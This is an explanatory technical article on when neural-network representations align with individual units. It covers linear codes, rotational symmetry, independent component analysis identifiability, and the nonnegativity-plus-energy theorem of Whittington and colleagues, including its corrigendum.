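# When learned representations align with individual units: the theoretical conditions

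## What does it mean for a representation to be axis-aligned?

Each layer of an artificial neural network turns the input into a list of numbers, called the layer's activation vector. Each number is the activity of one unit, or neuron. Two networks can carry the same information about a ball in a picture, such as its position and size, but arrange it differently. One network might have one unit that tracks position and another that tracks size, while in the other network both units respond to both variables. The same contrast appears in brains, where some cells fire for one variable, such as the animal's location, and others show mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to several variables. Most theory about when each arrangement should appear starts from a linear model of a single layer.

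### The linear model

Let e be the list of features: the variables in the data that the layer encodes. Let z be the activation vector. The encoding is linear if

z = Me + b

where M is a matrix with one row per unit and one column per feature, and b is a constant that shifts each unit's activity. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, built their theory on this equation. The entry in row j and column k of M gives the strength of unit j's response to feature k. The layer is axis-aligned when each row of M has at most one nonzero entry, so that no unit depends on more than one feature. A unit whose row has two or more nonzero entries is a mixed unit. The constant b plays no part in the definition.

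Take two features, two units and b = 0. The simplest aligned code is z₁ = e₁, z₂ = e₂. Rotating it by about 37 degrees gives a mixed code:

z₁ = 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂
z₂ = 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂

| Features (e₁, e₂) | Aligned code (z₁, z₂) | Rotated code (z₁, z₂) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.2, 1.4) |

The rotation loses no information. The squared length in the last row is 2 under both codes, and a later layer can recover e₁ exactly by computing 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂. But the rotation changes what an observer can learn from one unit. In the rotated code, features (1, 1) and (0.25, 0) both give z₁ = 0.2, so an observer who sees only z₁ can't distinguish them.

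The definition restricts rows but not columns, so several units may represent the same feature. Whittington and colleagues allow this deliberately. In their example, four copies replace one unit, each at half its activity, and the energy is unchanged because 4 × (½)² = 1. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use a stricter standard that also requires each feature to be represented by a single unit. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, keep the row-wise definition and call it "modular". Their wording also covers nonlinear codes, because it requires only that each unit be a function of at most one feature.

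Whether a representation is axis-aligned depends on which variables count as features. If the features were instead e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂, the aligned code above would be mixed. Elhage and colleagues share the intuition that "cat" and "car" are features while "cat + car" is a mixture, but they offer three working definitions of a feature and do not commit firmly to any of them. The theorems take the features as given, but researchers who study trained networks cannot, because they are not given e or M. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, therefore defines a mixed ("polysemantic") unit by experiment, as one that is strongly active for two distinct concepts and that alters the network's behaviour on both when its activity is changed.

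### The ingredients of training

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss (the measure of error) fastest. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, replacing its value t with max{t, 0}, so no activity falls below zero. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step, which under plain gradient descent amounts to a penalty on weight energy, the sum of the squared weights. An activity penalty penalizes activity energy, the mean squared length of the activation vector over the data. Whittington and colleagues apply both penalties because a network under an activity penalty alone could shrink its activity and compensate with very large weights in later layers.

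These ingredients differ in how rotation affects them. Activity energy is the same for both codes in the table, but a ReLU leaves the aligned vector (0, 1) unchanged and changes the rotated vector (−0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8).

### Privileged basis, alignment and superposition

Discussions of single units often run these three ideas together.

A layer has a privileged basis if something in the architecture, the loss or the optimiser treats the unit directions differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues give word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a language model's input, as an example of a representation without one. If every embedding is multiplied by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, the model computes exactly what it did before, but the embeddings have different axes. They say the transformer's residual stream, the running vector to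 which each block of the model adds its output, also lacks a privileged basis. The hidden layer of a transformer's MLP block has one because a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. However, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) points to arguments that coordinate-wise operations and the Adam optimiser may give the residual stream a privileged basis too.

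Alignment is a property of M, the code that the network learned. A privileged basis can make features more likely to lie on the axes, but Elhage and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee that they will. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) also notes that a network with a privileged basis could still spread each feature over a combination of units.

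A layer is in superposition when it encodes more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal. Suppose two units encode three features along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). Elhage and colleagues' formal test is whether the matrix MᵀM can be inverted, and here it cannot, because three directions in a plane are never linearly independent. Superposition always produces mixed units, because if each row of M had at most one nonzero entry, two units could carry at most two features. But mixed units can also occur without superposition. The rotated code has two units for two features, and both units are mixed. Barez and colleagues warn against inferring superposition from mixed units in real models, and cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which mixed units arose even though there were enough units for every feature.

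"Alignment" can also mean agreement between two networks, as in *Contravariance Theory* (2026), where a suitable map carries one network's layer onto the other's. De Varda and colleagues distinguish whether a single axis recurs across independently trained systems from whether it matches an interpretable feature, since neither property implies the other. For example, every network of some type could learn the same mixed unit, which would then recur without matching any single feature. The definition by rows of M concerns only the match with features.

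### How researchers score alignment

Most scores start from mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing a unit's activity reduces uncertainty about a feature. They differ in whether they then evaluate each feature or each unit.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the mutual information gap in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. For each feature, the gap is the information the most informative unit holds about it minus the information the second most informative unit holds, divided by the feature's entropy (its total uncertainty in bits). The score is the average over features. They designed it to give lower scores to rotated codes and to codes in which several units hold the same feature.

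Whittington and colleagues did not want to penalize features that several units share, so they defined a mutual information ratio. For each active unit, they divide its largest mutual information with any one feature by the sum of its mutual information with all features. They then average over units and rescale, so that 1 means every unit is informative about only one feature and 0 means every unit is equally informative about all features.

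The two scores differ in a simple example. Let e₁ and e₂ be independent, each −1 or +1 with equal probability, so each carries one bit.

| Code | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned: units e₁ and e₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Shared: units e₁, e₁ and e₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rotated: units 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Crowded: one unit 2e₁ + e₂, one constant unit | 1 | 0 |

The shared code satisfies the definition of axis-alignment but loses half its gap score. The crowded code gets a perfect gap score even though its one active unit holds both features. That unit takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3, which reveal both features completely, and no other unit carries information about either. The gap therefore measures compactness, meaning how few units hold each feature, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) classes it that way. *Measuring Disentanglement*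 (2020) notes that the number of units links compactness and axis-alignment. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) adds that no code can be perfect on both when there are more active units than features, and it gives priority to the unit-by-unit score. Both kinds of score are still used, and *GDLAM* (2026), a paper on pretraining for robots, defines one of each.

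The ratio also has weaknesses. In the rotated code, both features can be read from each unit, and exact mutual information is unaffected by the weights of 0.8 and 0.6. A unit with weights 0.99 and 0.1 would also score zero, although most people would call it nearly aligned. Estimates from real data blur small differences in activity, usually by sorting it into bins, but Hsu and colleagues found that the result then depends heavily on the choice of bins.

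Correlated features cause a different error. Suppose e₁ and e₂ agree 90% of the time. A unit that encodes e₁ alone also carries about 0.53 bits about e₂, so the perfectly aligned code scores only 0.31 on the ratio. Dorrell and colleagues correct for this by measuring the information a unit carries about each feature given all the others, so the aligned code scores 1 again.

### Three claims to keep apart

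A statement such as "nonnegativity leads to aligned units" can mean any of the following:

1. An aligned optimum exists: some aligned code reaches the lowest possible loss.
2. All optima are aligned: every code that reaches the lowest loss is aligned.
3. Training finds one: gradient descent, from a realistic starting point, ends at an aligned code.

Three made-up losses show the differences, each depending only on the angle θ by which the two-unit code is rotated. The code is aligned at 0 and 90 degrees, and the rotated code above is at about 37 degrees. If the loss is the same at every angle, as it is when nothing in the network distinguishes one rotation from another, an aligned code is optimal, but so is a mixed code at almost any angle. The gradient is zero, so training leaves the angle unchanged. If the loss is sin²(2θ), only aligned codes are optimal, and gradient descent from 37 degrees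 reaches 0. If the loss is sin²(4θ) + 0.1 sin²(2θ), the aligned codes are still the only optimal ones, but there is also a local minimum at 45 degrees, separated from 0 by a peak near 23 degrees. Gradient descent from 37 degrees therefore settles at 45, where each unit mixes the two features equally.

If an optimum exists, claim 2 implies claim 1. It does not imply claim 3, and the last loss is a counterexample. Claim 3 can also hold without claim 2, because a training method could favour aligned codes among many equally good ones.

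The main theorems are about optimal codes. Whittington and colleagues prove, for linear codes under stated conditions on the features, that every nonnegative code of minimal energy is aligned. Dorrell and colleagues give a condition on the data that holds exactly when the optimal linear code is aligned. Neither theorem proves that gradient descent reaches an optimal code. Both papers support that step with experiments, by training networks and scoring the representations they learn.

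### Reading a network unit by unit

Much of interpretability research, the study of what networks compute internally, would be far easier if units were aligned, because a researcher could list the units, find out what each one tracks, and follow the computation from unit to unit. De Varda and colleagues explain that if the axes are arbitrary, studying single units recovers nothing that a random direction would not, and only methods that search for directions or subspaces make sense. They add that if the axes are special, single-unit analysis is justified, and the common similarity measures that ignore rotations miss real structure.

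The usual response to mixed units is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. It requires extra training and reconstructs the original activity imperfectly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this second network is always necessary. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B a grammar task, choosing the verb form that agrees with the subject ("are" after "The parents"). They then looked for the smallest set of units that preserves the model's preference for the right verb when every other unit in the same layers is fixed at its average.

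The choice of coordinates made a large difference. Sets drawn from the MLP's hidden units, where the nonlinearity acts, were about 100 times smaller than sets drawn from its outputs, which are only a linear transformation of those units. With a better method for ranking units, around 200 hidden units were enough for near-perfect results, about the same number as with a sparse autoencoder's features. Arora and colleagues suggest the privileged basis as the explanation, which is plausible. The results are good evidence that the hidden units are a useful place to look, but weaker evidence of alignment in the strict sense, since a unit that helps to choose between "is" and "are" may also respond to features that this task never varies.

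## Why does a rotationally symmetric network have no reason to use single units?

In the grammar task, single units were most useful where a nonlinearity acts on each of them. Without a nonlinearity, a layer's units can be no different from any other directions. The simplest case is a network with one linear hidden layer, where algebra shows that an aligned code and all its rotated versions have the same loss.

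### Rotating a linear hidden layer

Let x be the input, W_in the matrix of weights into the hidden layer and W_out the matrix of weights out of it. The activation vector is z = W_in x, and the output is W_out z. Choose any rotation R, which is a matrix with RᵀR = I. Replace W_in by R W_in and W_out by W_out Rᵀ. Then:

- The output stays the same, because W_out RᵀR W_in x = W_out W_in x.
- The activity energy stays the same, because the new activation vector Rz has the same length as z on every input.
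- The weight energy stays the same, because R preserves the length of each column of W_in, and Rᵀ preserves the length of each row of W_out.

A bias in the hidden layer makes no difference, as long as R rotates it too.

For example, suppose the inputs are two independent features, each −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the network has to reproduce them. If both weight matrices are the identity, the code is aligned. After the 37-degree rotation, the rows of W_in are (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and W_out is the transpose of W_in. Both networks reproduce the features exactly, with an activity energy of 2 and a weight energy of 4.

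Without the energy penalties, any invertible matrix can replace R, as with word embeddings (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026, *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*). Such a matrix can stretch a unit, for example by doubling the first unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights. This doesn't change the output but raises the weight energy from 4 to 6.25, so weight decay rules it out. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) shows that this kind of penalty reduces the symmetry from all invertible matrices to the orthogonal ones, but no further.

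Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) find more generally, in *Not all solutions are created equal*, that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function while representing their inputs differently. They also find that networks which tolerate noise in their weights have less freedom in their representations. But noise with the same variance on every weight does the same average damage to a network and to a rotated version of it, so robustness to this noise doesn't favor representations aligned with individual units either.

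If the loss is the same for every rotation and there are two or more features, the optima can't all be aligned, so the second of the three claims is false. There may be no aligned optimum at all. Rotation doesn't change MᵀM, the matrix of inner products between the columns of M, and this matrix must be diagonal in an aligned code. If the best codes have columns like (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose inner product is 0.6, no rotation will align them.

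### Why gradient descent does not help

Plain gradient descent doesn't favour aligned codes over other equally good ones. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, prove that gradient descent commutes with rotations of the weights. Rotating and then taking a step gives the same weights as taking the step and then rotating, provided the loss is rewritten in the rotated coordinates. They apply this to rotations of the network's inputs, but their lemma holds for any loss. Rotating the hidden layer leaves the loss function unchanged, so in that case it doesn't need rewriting.

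The gradient for W_in is W_outᵀ times the output error times xᵀ, averaged over the data. Rotating the hidden layer by R does not change the output error and replaces W_outᵀ with R W_outᵀ, so the gradient rotates with the weights. The gradients for W_out and for the two energy penalties rotate in the same way.

For a numerical example of one step, we return to the two-feature network but start W_out at half its correct size. The loss is half the mean squared error, and the step size is 0.4.

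| | Aligned start | Rotated start |
|---|---|---|
| First unit before the step | e₁ | 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ |
| First unit after the step | 1.1e₁ | 0.88e₁ − 0.66e₂ |
| Output before the step | 0.5 × target | 0.5 × target |
| Output after the step | 0.77 × target | 0.77 × target |

Both networks improve by the same amount, and the mixed unit stays mixed in the same proportions.

If the initial weights are drawn independently from the same zero-mean Gaussian distribution, their probability density depends only on the sum of their squares. Rotation doesn't change that sum, so a starting point and its rotated version are equally likely. Each training step preserves this equality, so a trained network and its rotated version are equally likely too.

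Each column of M lists how strongly the units respond to one feature. After training, that column is equally likely to point in any direction, so with probability one none of its entries is exactly zero. If the network encodes at least two features, then with probability one every unit responds to all of them, and the code is not aligned.

A direction can lie close to a unit's axis by chance, but only in very small layers. With two units, a random direction lies within 5 degrees of an axis about 11% of the time. With three units, the probability is about 1%, and with ten it is below one in a billion.

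Whittington and colleagues trained linear networks with one hidden layer on orthogonal mixtures of six independent, uniformly distributed features. The networks learned mixed units when they had no constraints, and also when they had both energy penalties but no nonnegativity constraint.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Nothing acts on the hidden units one at a time. If the same elementwise nonlinearity acts on every unit, a symmetry under reordering the units remains, as *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes, but reordering never mixes features.
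- Any penalty treats all directions in the hidden layer alike. L2 penalties of equal strength do, while L1 penalties, which add up absolute values, do not.
- The optimiser is gradient descent, with or without random batches and momentum. Li and colleagues list Adam and AdaGrad as exceptions.
- The starting weights have a rotation-invariant distribution. Independent Gaussian weights of equal variance qualify, but independent uniform weights do not, because their joint distribution fills a cube.

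If we drop one of these assumptions, we can no longer prove that the code will be mixed, but we still haven't shown that it will be aligned.

### The same symmetry at the input

Features that arrive on separate input coordinates need not stay separate, because a fully connected first layer has its own rotational symmetry, even if the hidden units are nonlinear. Each hidden unit depends on the input only through a weighted sum, so rotating the weights cancels any rotation of the inputs. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) states that, for this symmetry to hold, the starting weights must be zero or come from a rotation-invariant distribution.

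Li and colleagues give a simple task where this matters. Each input has a single nonzero coordinate, either +1 or −1, and the label is its sign. Adding up the coordinates solves the task. A rotation-invariant learner, however, can base its prediction only on the inner products between the new input and the training inputs. If the new input's nonzero coordinate was zero in every training input, all those products are zero whatever its sign, so the learner can only guess.

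More data eventually fixes this example, but noise brings the problem back. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, study a target that equals one of d input coordinates plus noise of variance σ². The learner gets m noisy labels for each of d orthogonal inputs. They prove that the expected error of any rotation-invariant learner, beyond the unavoidable noise, is at least

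(d − 1)/d × σ²/(σ² + m)

With d = 100, σ² = 1 and m = 9, the bound is about 0.1, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Simple learners without the symmetry do much better. A rotation-invariant learner has to perform equally well on every rotated version of the task, so it can't exploit this target's alignment with an axis. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves a similar limit for the logistic loss, which is common in classification.

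These results are about predictions rather than hidden units, so they are not direct evidence about alignment, but they show that the symmetry has measurable consequences.

### When the data look the same after a rotation

Even if something singles out the units, such as a penalty on statistical dependence between them, it can recover the features only if the data contain some information about which variables are the features.

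Rotating independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and equal variance does not change their joint distribution. Let e₁ and e₂ be two such features with variance 1. The mixed unit 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and so does 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂. Their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. The mixed pair therefore has the same joint distribution as the original pair, so we cannot use the distribution to tell which pair is the original. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) shows this for any number of features from the density, which is proportional to exp(−½‖e‖²) and so depends only on the length of e. Statisticians have long known this problem as "factor rotation" in factor analysis.

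With other distributions, the mixing can be detected. If e₁ and e₂ are −1 or +1 instead, the mixed units are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because the second is 1.4 whenever the first is 0.2. Independent component analysis (ICA) aims to recover independent features from such mixtures. Comon's theorem, restated in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021), guarantees that the features of a linear mixture can be recovered, except for their order and scale, if at most one of them is Gaussian.

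Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for smooth densities, and with two features it fits on one line. If the mixed units z₁ and z₂ are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a function of z₁ plus a function of z₂, so its mixed second derivative is zero. For the 37-degree rotation, that derivative equals

0.48 × [(log p₁)″(e₁) − (log p₂)″(e₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the densities of the features. The first term depends only on e₁ and the second only on e₂, so the difference can be zero everywhere only if both are the same constant. Then both log densities are quadratic with the same curvature, which means that both features are Gaussian with the same variance.

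However, this information is useless to a network whose loss does not depend on it. Ladewig and colleagues point out that the loss of a linear network with squared error depends only on the second moments of the data (variances and covariances, if the means are zero), so features that are −1 or +1 give the same loss as Gaussian features with the same second moments.

### Nonlinear mixtures

Comon's guarantee also requires linear mixing. Nonlinear ICA allows the data to be x = f(e) for any smooth invertible function f. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) shows that this problem always has infinitely many solutions. The usual reference is their 1999 journal paper, and Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the idea to a 1952 construction by Darmois.

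With two observed variables, the construction keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ with its conditional rank, which is the probability, given x₁, that the second variable is no larger than x₂. This rank is uniform between 0 and 1 for every value of x₁, so it is independent of x₁.

Let the features e₁ and e₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the observed variables be x₁ = e₁ + e₂ and x₂ = e₂. Suppose the features are (0.1, 0.3), so that x₁ = 0.4. Among all cases with a sum of 0.4, e₂ is uniform between 0 and 0.4, so its conditional rank is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The sum's own rank is 0.4²/2 = 0.08, which makes the new pair (0.08, 0.75). The two new variables are independent and uniform, like the features, and they determine the features exactly, but each depends on both features.

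For more variables, *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes the same procedure as a recursion that replaces each variable with its rank given all the earlier ones. The procedure doesn't have to start from x₁. One could transform the data first and start from almost any function of them, so there are infinitely many solutions. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that any observed variable could pass for an independent component. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that the construction produces independent outputs even when the true features are dependent. Statistically independent units are therefore weak evidence that the features have been found.

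Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a theorem of the same kind aimed at disentanglement. Take two or more independent features with a probability density. There are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(e) has exactly the same distribution as e, although every component of f(e) depends on every feature almost everywhere. The proof builds f in four steps:

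1. Replace each feature by its rank, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each rank into a standard Gaussian value.
3. Apply a rotation whose matrix has no zero entries. The distribution stays the same, because it is Gaussian.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

For uniform features, with the 37-degree rotation in step 3 and rounded values:

| Features e | After step 2 | After step 3 | f(e) |
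|---|---|---|---|
| (0.84, 0.50) | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.79, 0.73) |
| (0.84, 0.84) | (1, 1) | (0.2, 1.4) | (0.58, 0.92) |

Changing only the second feature changes both components of f(e). For any process that generates data from e, another generates the same data from f(e). A method that has only the data can't tell which process produced them, and a code aligned with e mixes the components of f(e).

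### What the impossibility results leave open

Both constructions need a lot of freedom in the choice of function. For uniform features, Locatello and colleagues' f is nonlinear, so a linear code z = Me + b cannot reproduce it. Allowing only linear codes, as Whittington and colleagues' theory does, therefore excludes this construction, but Gaussian features remain a problem. In *Publications*, his annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen says that the 1999 paper also proposes an identifiable version with a strongly restricted nonlinearity.

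The constructions also treat the data as independent samples with no time order. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that temporal structure, or an additional observed variable such as a subject's identity, can make the features identifiable even under general nonlinear mixing. Temporal structure can also make Gaussian features identifiable. Suppose e₁ changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between successive moments, and e₂ changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1. Under the 37-degree rotation, the covariance between one unit now and the other unit a moment earlier is 0.48 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.38, whereas the same covariance between the true features is zero.

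Without such extra structure the negative result holds, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) still starts from it. Locatello and colleagues state their theorem only for independent features, though they expect it to extend to dependent ones. They do not rule out learning disentangled codes in practice, but conclude that it requires assumptions about the model, which select certain solutions, and about the data, which make those solutions the right ones.

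Their experiments suggest that the methods of the time lacked suitable built-in assumptions. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven data sets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without the true labels.

### Two requirements

For units to align with the true features, therefore, the layer must have a privileged basis, and whatever creates that basis must also put those features on the units. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er, 2026) makes a similar distinction between axes that are merely unique and axes that match the structure of the training objective.

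A network can meet the first requirement and fail the second. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) applies an L2 penalty of a different strength to each hidden unit. This reduces the rotational symmetry to reflections at the best solutions, where each unit encodes one principal component, a direction of greatest remaining variance in the data. Suppose the data consist of two features with equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. Their principal components are proportional to e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂, so every optimal network has the same two units, up to sign, and both mix the features.

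## How do nonnegativity and an energy penalty favour one feature per unit?

Requiring every unit's activity to be nonnegative gives a layer a privileged basis. Combined with an energy penalty, this constraint can also align each feature with a single unit. Whittington and colleagues prove this for linear codes of independent features. A linear unit needs a bias to keep its activity nonnegative, and a unit that mixes features needs a larger bias, which uses more energy.

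### The price of a mixed unit

Their first theorem concerns independent features, each with mean 0, variance σ² and values between −a and a. The code is z = Me + b, no activity is negative, and the variances of the units add up to a constant C. Under these conditions, every code with the lowest possible activity energy is aligned. The proof takes four steps:

1. The mean square of any variable is its variance plus its squared mean. The features have mean 0, so the mean of unit j is its bias bⱼ, and the total activity energy is C + Σⱼ bⱼ².
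2. The activity of unit j is lowest when every feature with a positive weight is at −a and every feature with a negative weight is at a. Independent features can reach these extremes together, so the bias must be at least a × Σₖ|Mⱼₖ|. Any larger bias wastes energy, so the best code uses exactly this one.
3. Squaring the sum gives the squares of the weights plus the products of different weights. The squares add up to C/σ² over all units, because the total variance is σ² times the sum of squared weights. The energy is therefore

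 (1 + a²/σ²) C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

4. All the codes share the first term. The second, the cross term, is never negative, and it is zero exactly when no row of M has two nonzero entries.

The proof needs independence only in step 2, and Dorrell and colleagues show that dependent features also give aligned codes if their extreme values can still occur together.

For a numerical example, let two features be uniform between −1 and 1, so that a = 1 and σ² = 1/3. Two units encode them with a total variance of 2/3. The aligned code is z₁ = e₁ + 1 and z₂ = e₂ + 1. Rotating the code leaves its variance at 2/3 but changes the bias it needs:

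| Weights in each unit (sizes) | Smallest bias per unit | Energy with that bias | Energy if activity may be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (aligned) | 1 | 8/3 ≈ 2.67 | 2/3 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 1.4 | 4.59 | 2/3 |
| 0.71 and 0.71 (45 degrees) | 1.41 | 14/3 ≈ 4.67 | 2/3 |

In the second row, for instance, the biases contribute 2 × 1.4² = 3.92 and the variance contributes 0.67.

At a general angle θ, the energy is 8/3 + 2|sin 2θ|. This function has a sharp corner at θ = 0, where a smooth loss would have a rounded minimum. For small angles, the extra energy grows in proportion to the angle, and a rotation of one degree already adds 0.07. The optimum therefore has weights of exactly zero. An L1 penalty on weights produces exact zeros for the same reason, and the squared bias in step 2 is the square of a row's L1 norm.

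### Why one constraint is not enough

Without the nonnegativity constraint (last column of the table), the best bias is zero and all three codes have the same energy, as expected from the symmetry argument. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, also credit nonnegativity, not the L2 energy cost, with breaking the rotational symmetry.

Without the energy penalty, adding a bias does not increase the objective. A bias of 2 on each unit keeps all three codes in the table positive, so they satisfy the nonnegativity constraint equally well.

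The theorem also relies on the fixed total variance. Without this constraint, the lowest-energy code would be z = 0, which encodes nothing. Even with it, an optimal code can lose a feature. If one unit is √2(e₁ + 1) and the other is always zero, the total variance is still 2/3 and the energy is still 8/3. This code is one of the optima and satisfies the definition of alignment, but it contains no information about e₂.

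### Nonnegative independent component analysis

The idea that nonnegativity can identify features predates this theorem. *Conditions for nonnegative independent component analysis* (Plumbley, 2002) studied linear mixtures of independent features that are nonnegative and take values arbitrarily close to zero. *Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks* (Pehlevan, Mohan and Chklovskii, 2017) explains that Plumbley's method has two steps.

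The method first whitens the data with a linear transformation that makes the variables uncorrelated, each with variance 1. Unlike ordinary whitening, this step keeps the mean, because subtracting it would destroy the information about where zero lies. If the features also have variance 1, the whitened data are a rotation of the features. The method then looks for a rotation that makes every output nonnegative. By Plumbley's theorem, the outputs are then the features in some order.

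If an output gives some feature a negative weight, the output goes negative whenever that feature is large and the others are near zero. For example, if two features range from 0 to 2, the mixed output 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ falls to −1.2 when e₁ = 0 and e₂ = 2. The outputs must be nonnegative, so the weights must be too. The weights also form a rotation matrix, whose rows are orthogonal, and two rows of nonnegative numbers can be orthogonal only if they never have nonzero entries in the same column. With as many outputs as features, each output must therefore carry exactly one feature.

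Plumbley needs no energy penalty because the outputs in his model have no adjustable bias that could lift them above zero. Whittington and colleagues allow such a bias but use an energy penalty to discourage it. Pehlevan and colleagues note that the mixing matrix in Plumbley's problem may contain negative entries, unlike the one in nonnegative matrix factorization, a related method.

*Algorithms for nonnegative independent component analysis* (Plumbley, 2003) turned the theorem into the optimisation problem of finding the rotation whose outputs, with negative values set to zero, best reconstruct the whitened data. *Blind Separation of Positive Sources by Globally Convergent Gradient Search* (Oja and Plumbley, 2004) proved that a gradient method reaches the features. This proof establishes the third claim, that training finds an aligned code, but only for a procedure that whitens the data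 and then searches among rotations, and ordinary network training does neither.

### Recovering features from mixed data

The first theorem of Whittington and colleagues says nothing about where the features come from or what a later layer does with the code. Their second theorem adds both. The network observes x = De, where D is a mixing matrix, and must predict x from its code. In the corrected version, the assumptions are:

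- The features meet the same conditions as before.
- The columns of D are orthogonal and have the same length s ("scaled orthonormal").
- The code is linear in the features, z = Me + b, and no activity is negative.
- A linear readout predicts the data exactly, x = Wz + c, where c is a constant.
- The readout norm ‖W‖², the sum of the squared readout weights, has a fixed value K.

Every code of minimal activity energy is then aligned, and at least one unit represents each feature.

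The readout now does the job that the fixed variance did before. Exact prediction requires WM = D. The smallest readout that satisfies this equation is W = DM⁺, where the pseudoinverse M⁺ is the matrix that recovers e from Me. Because the columns of D are orthogonal with length s, this readout's norm is s²‖M⁺‖². For k features, the product ‖M‖²‖M⁺‖² is at least k², so a code with small weights needs a large readout:

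‖M‖² ≥ k²s²/K

Substituting this into the earlier formula gives

energy ≥ (σ² + a²) k²s²/K + a² × (the same sum over products of weights)

An aligned code that gives every feature the same total squared weight reaches the lower bound with a cross term of zero. Any other code that reaches the bound also has a cross term of zero, so it is aligned too.

If D is the identity matrix, K = 2 and the two features are uniform as before, the bound is (4/3) × 4/2 = 8/3. The code that dropped e₂ no longer qualifies, because no readout can predict e₂ from it. An aligned code with unequal weights, such as 1.2 on e₁ and 0.75 on e₂, has almost exactly the same energy but needs a readout norm of 2.47, which exceeds K. To predict exactly with a limited readout, the network must therefore represent both features equally strongly.

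### What the corrigendum changed

The version published in 2023 made weaker assumptions, but its proof was wrong. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found the error, and Whittington and colleagues issued a corrected version with three changes to the statement.

The corrected theorem requires the code to be linear in the features. The original proof inferred the code from the prediction, but a prediction doesn't determine the code when there are more units than features. For example, if the readout computes z₁ − z₂, adding the same amount to both units leaves the output unchanged. That amount can be a nonlinear function of the features, and it can keep the units nonnegative using less energy than a bias would. The corrigendum shows that the theorem is false without the linearity assumption by giving a nonlinear mixed code with half the energy of the best linear one.

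They also fix the readout norm, which the published theorem only required to be finite. If the norm only has to be finite, no code has the lowest energy, because shrinking any code and enlarging the readout to match lowers the energy without changing the predictions. For example, shrinking the aligned code above by a factor of 10 cuts its energy from 2.67 to 0.027 and raises the readout norm from 2 to 200. The energy can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it, because a code of all zeros predicts nothing. A mixed code's energy can approach zero in the same way, so the energy penalty no longer favours aligned codes over mixed ones. An upper limit on the norm would also solve the problem, since the lowest-energy code would reach that limit.

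The third change replaces z > 0 with z ≥ 0. In the best code, units equal zero when their feature is at its extreme, so a strict inequality would exclude that code.

### Mixing matrices with overlapping columns

When the columns are orthogonal, each feature moves the data in a direction at right angles to the others. Whittington and colleagues prove that a random matrix with independent zero-mean entries has nearly orthogonal columns when it has many rows and few columns. With 50 rows, for instance, the cosine between two columns is typically about 0.14.

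For other matrices, they give an intuitive argument but no proof. They replace the fixed norm with a penalty, making the loss the activity energy plus β‖W‖². For orthogonal columns of different lengths, they find an aligned solution that satisfies the conditions for an optimum, but they don't show in general that it is the best one. For an arbitrary D, they propose that aligned codes are preferred when β is small.

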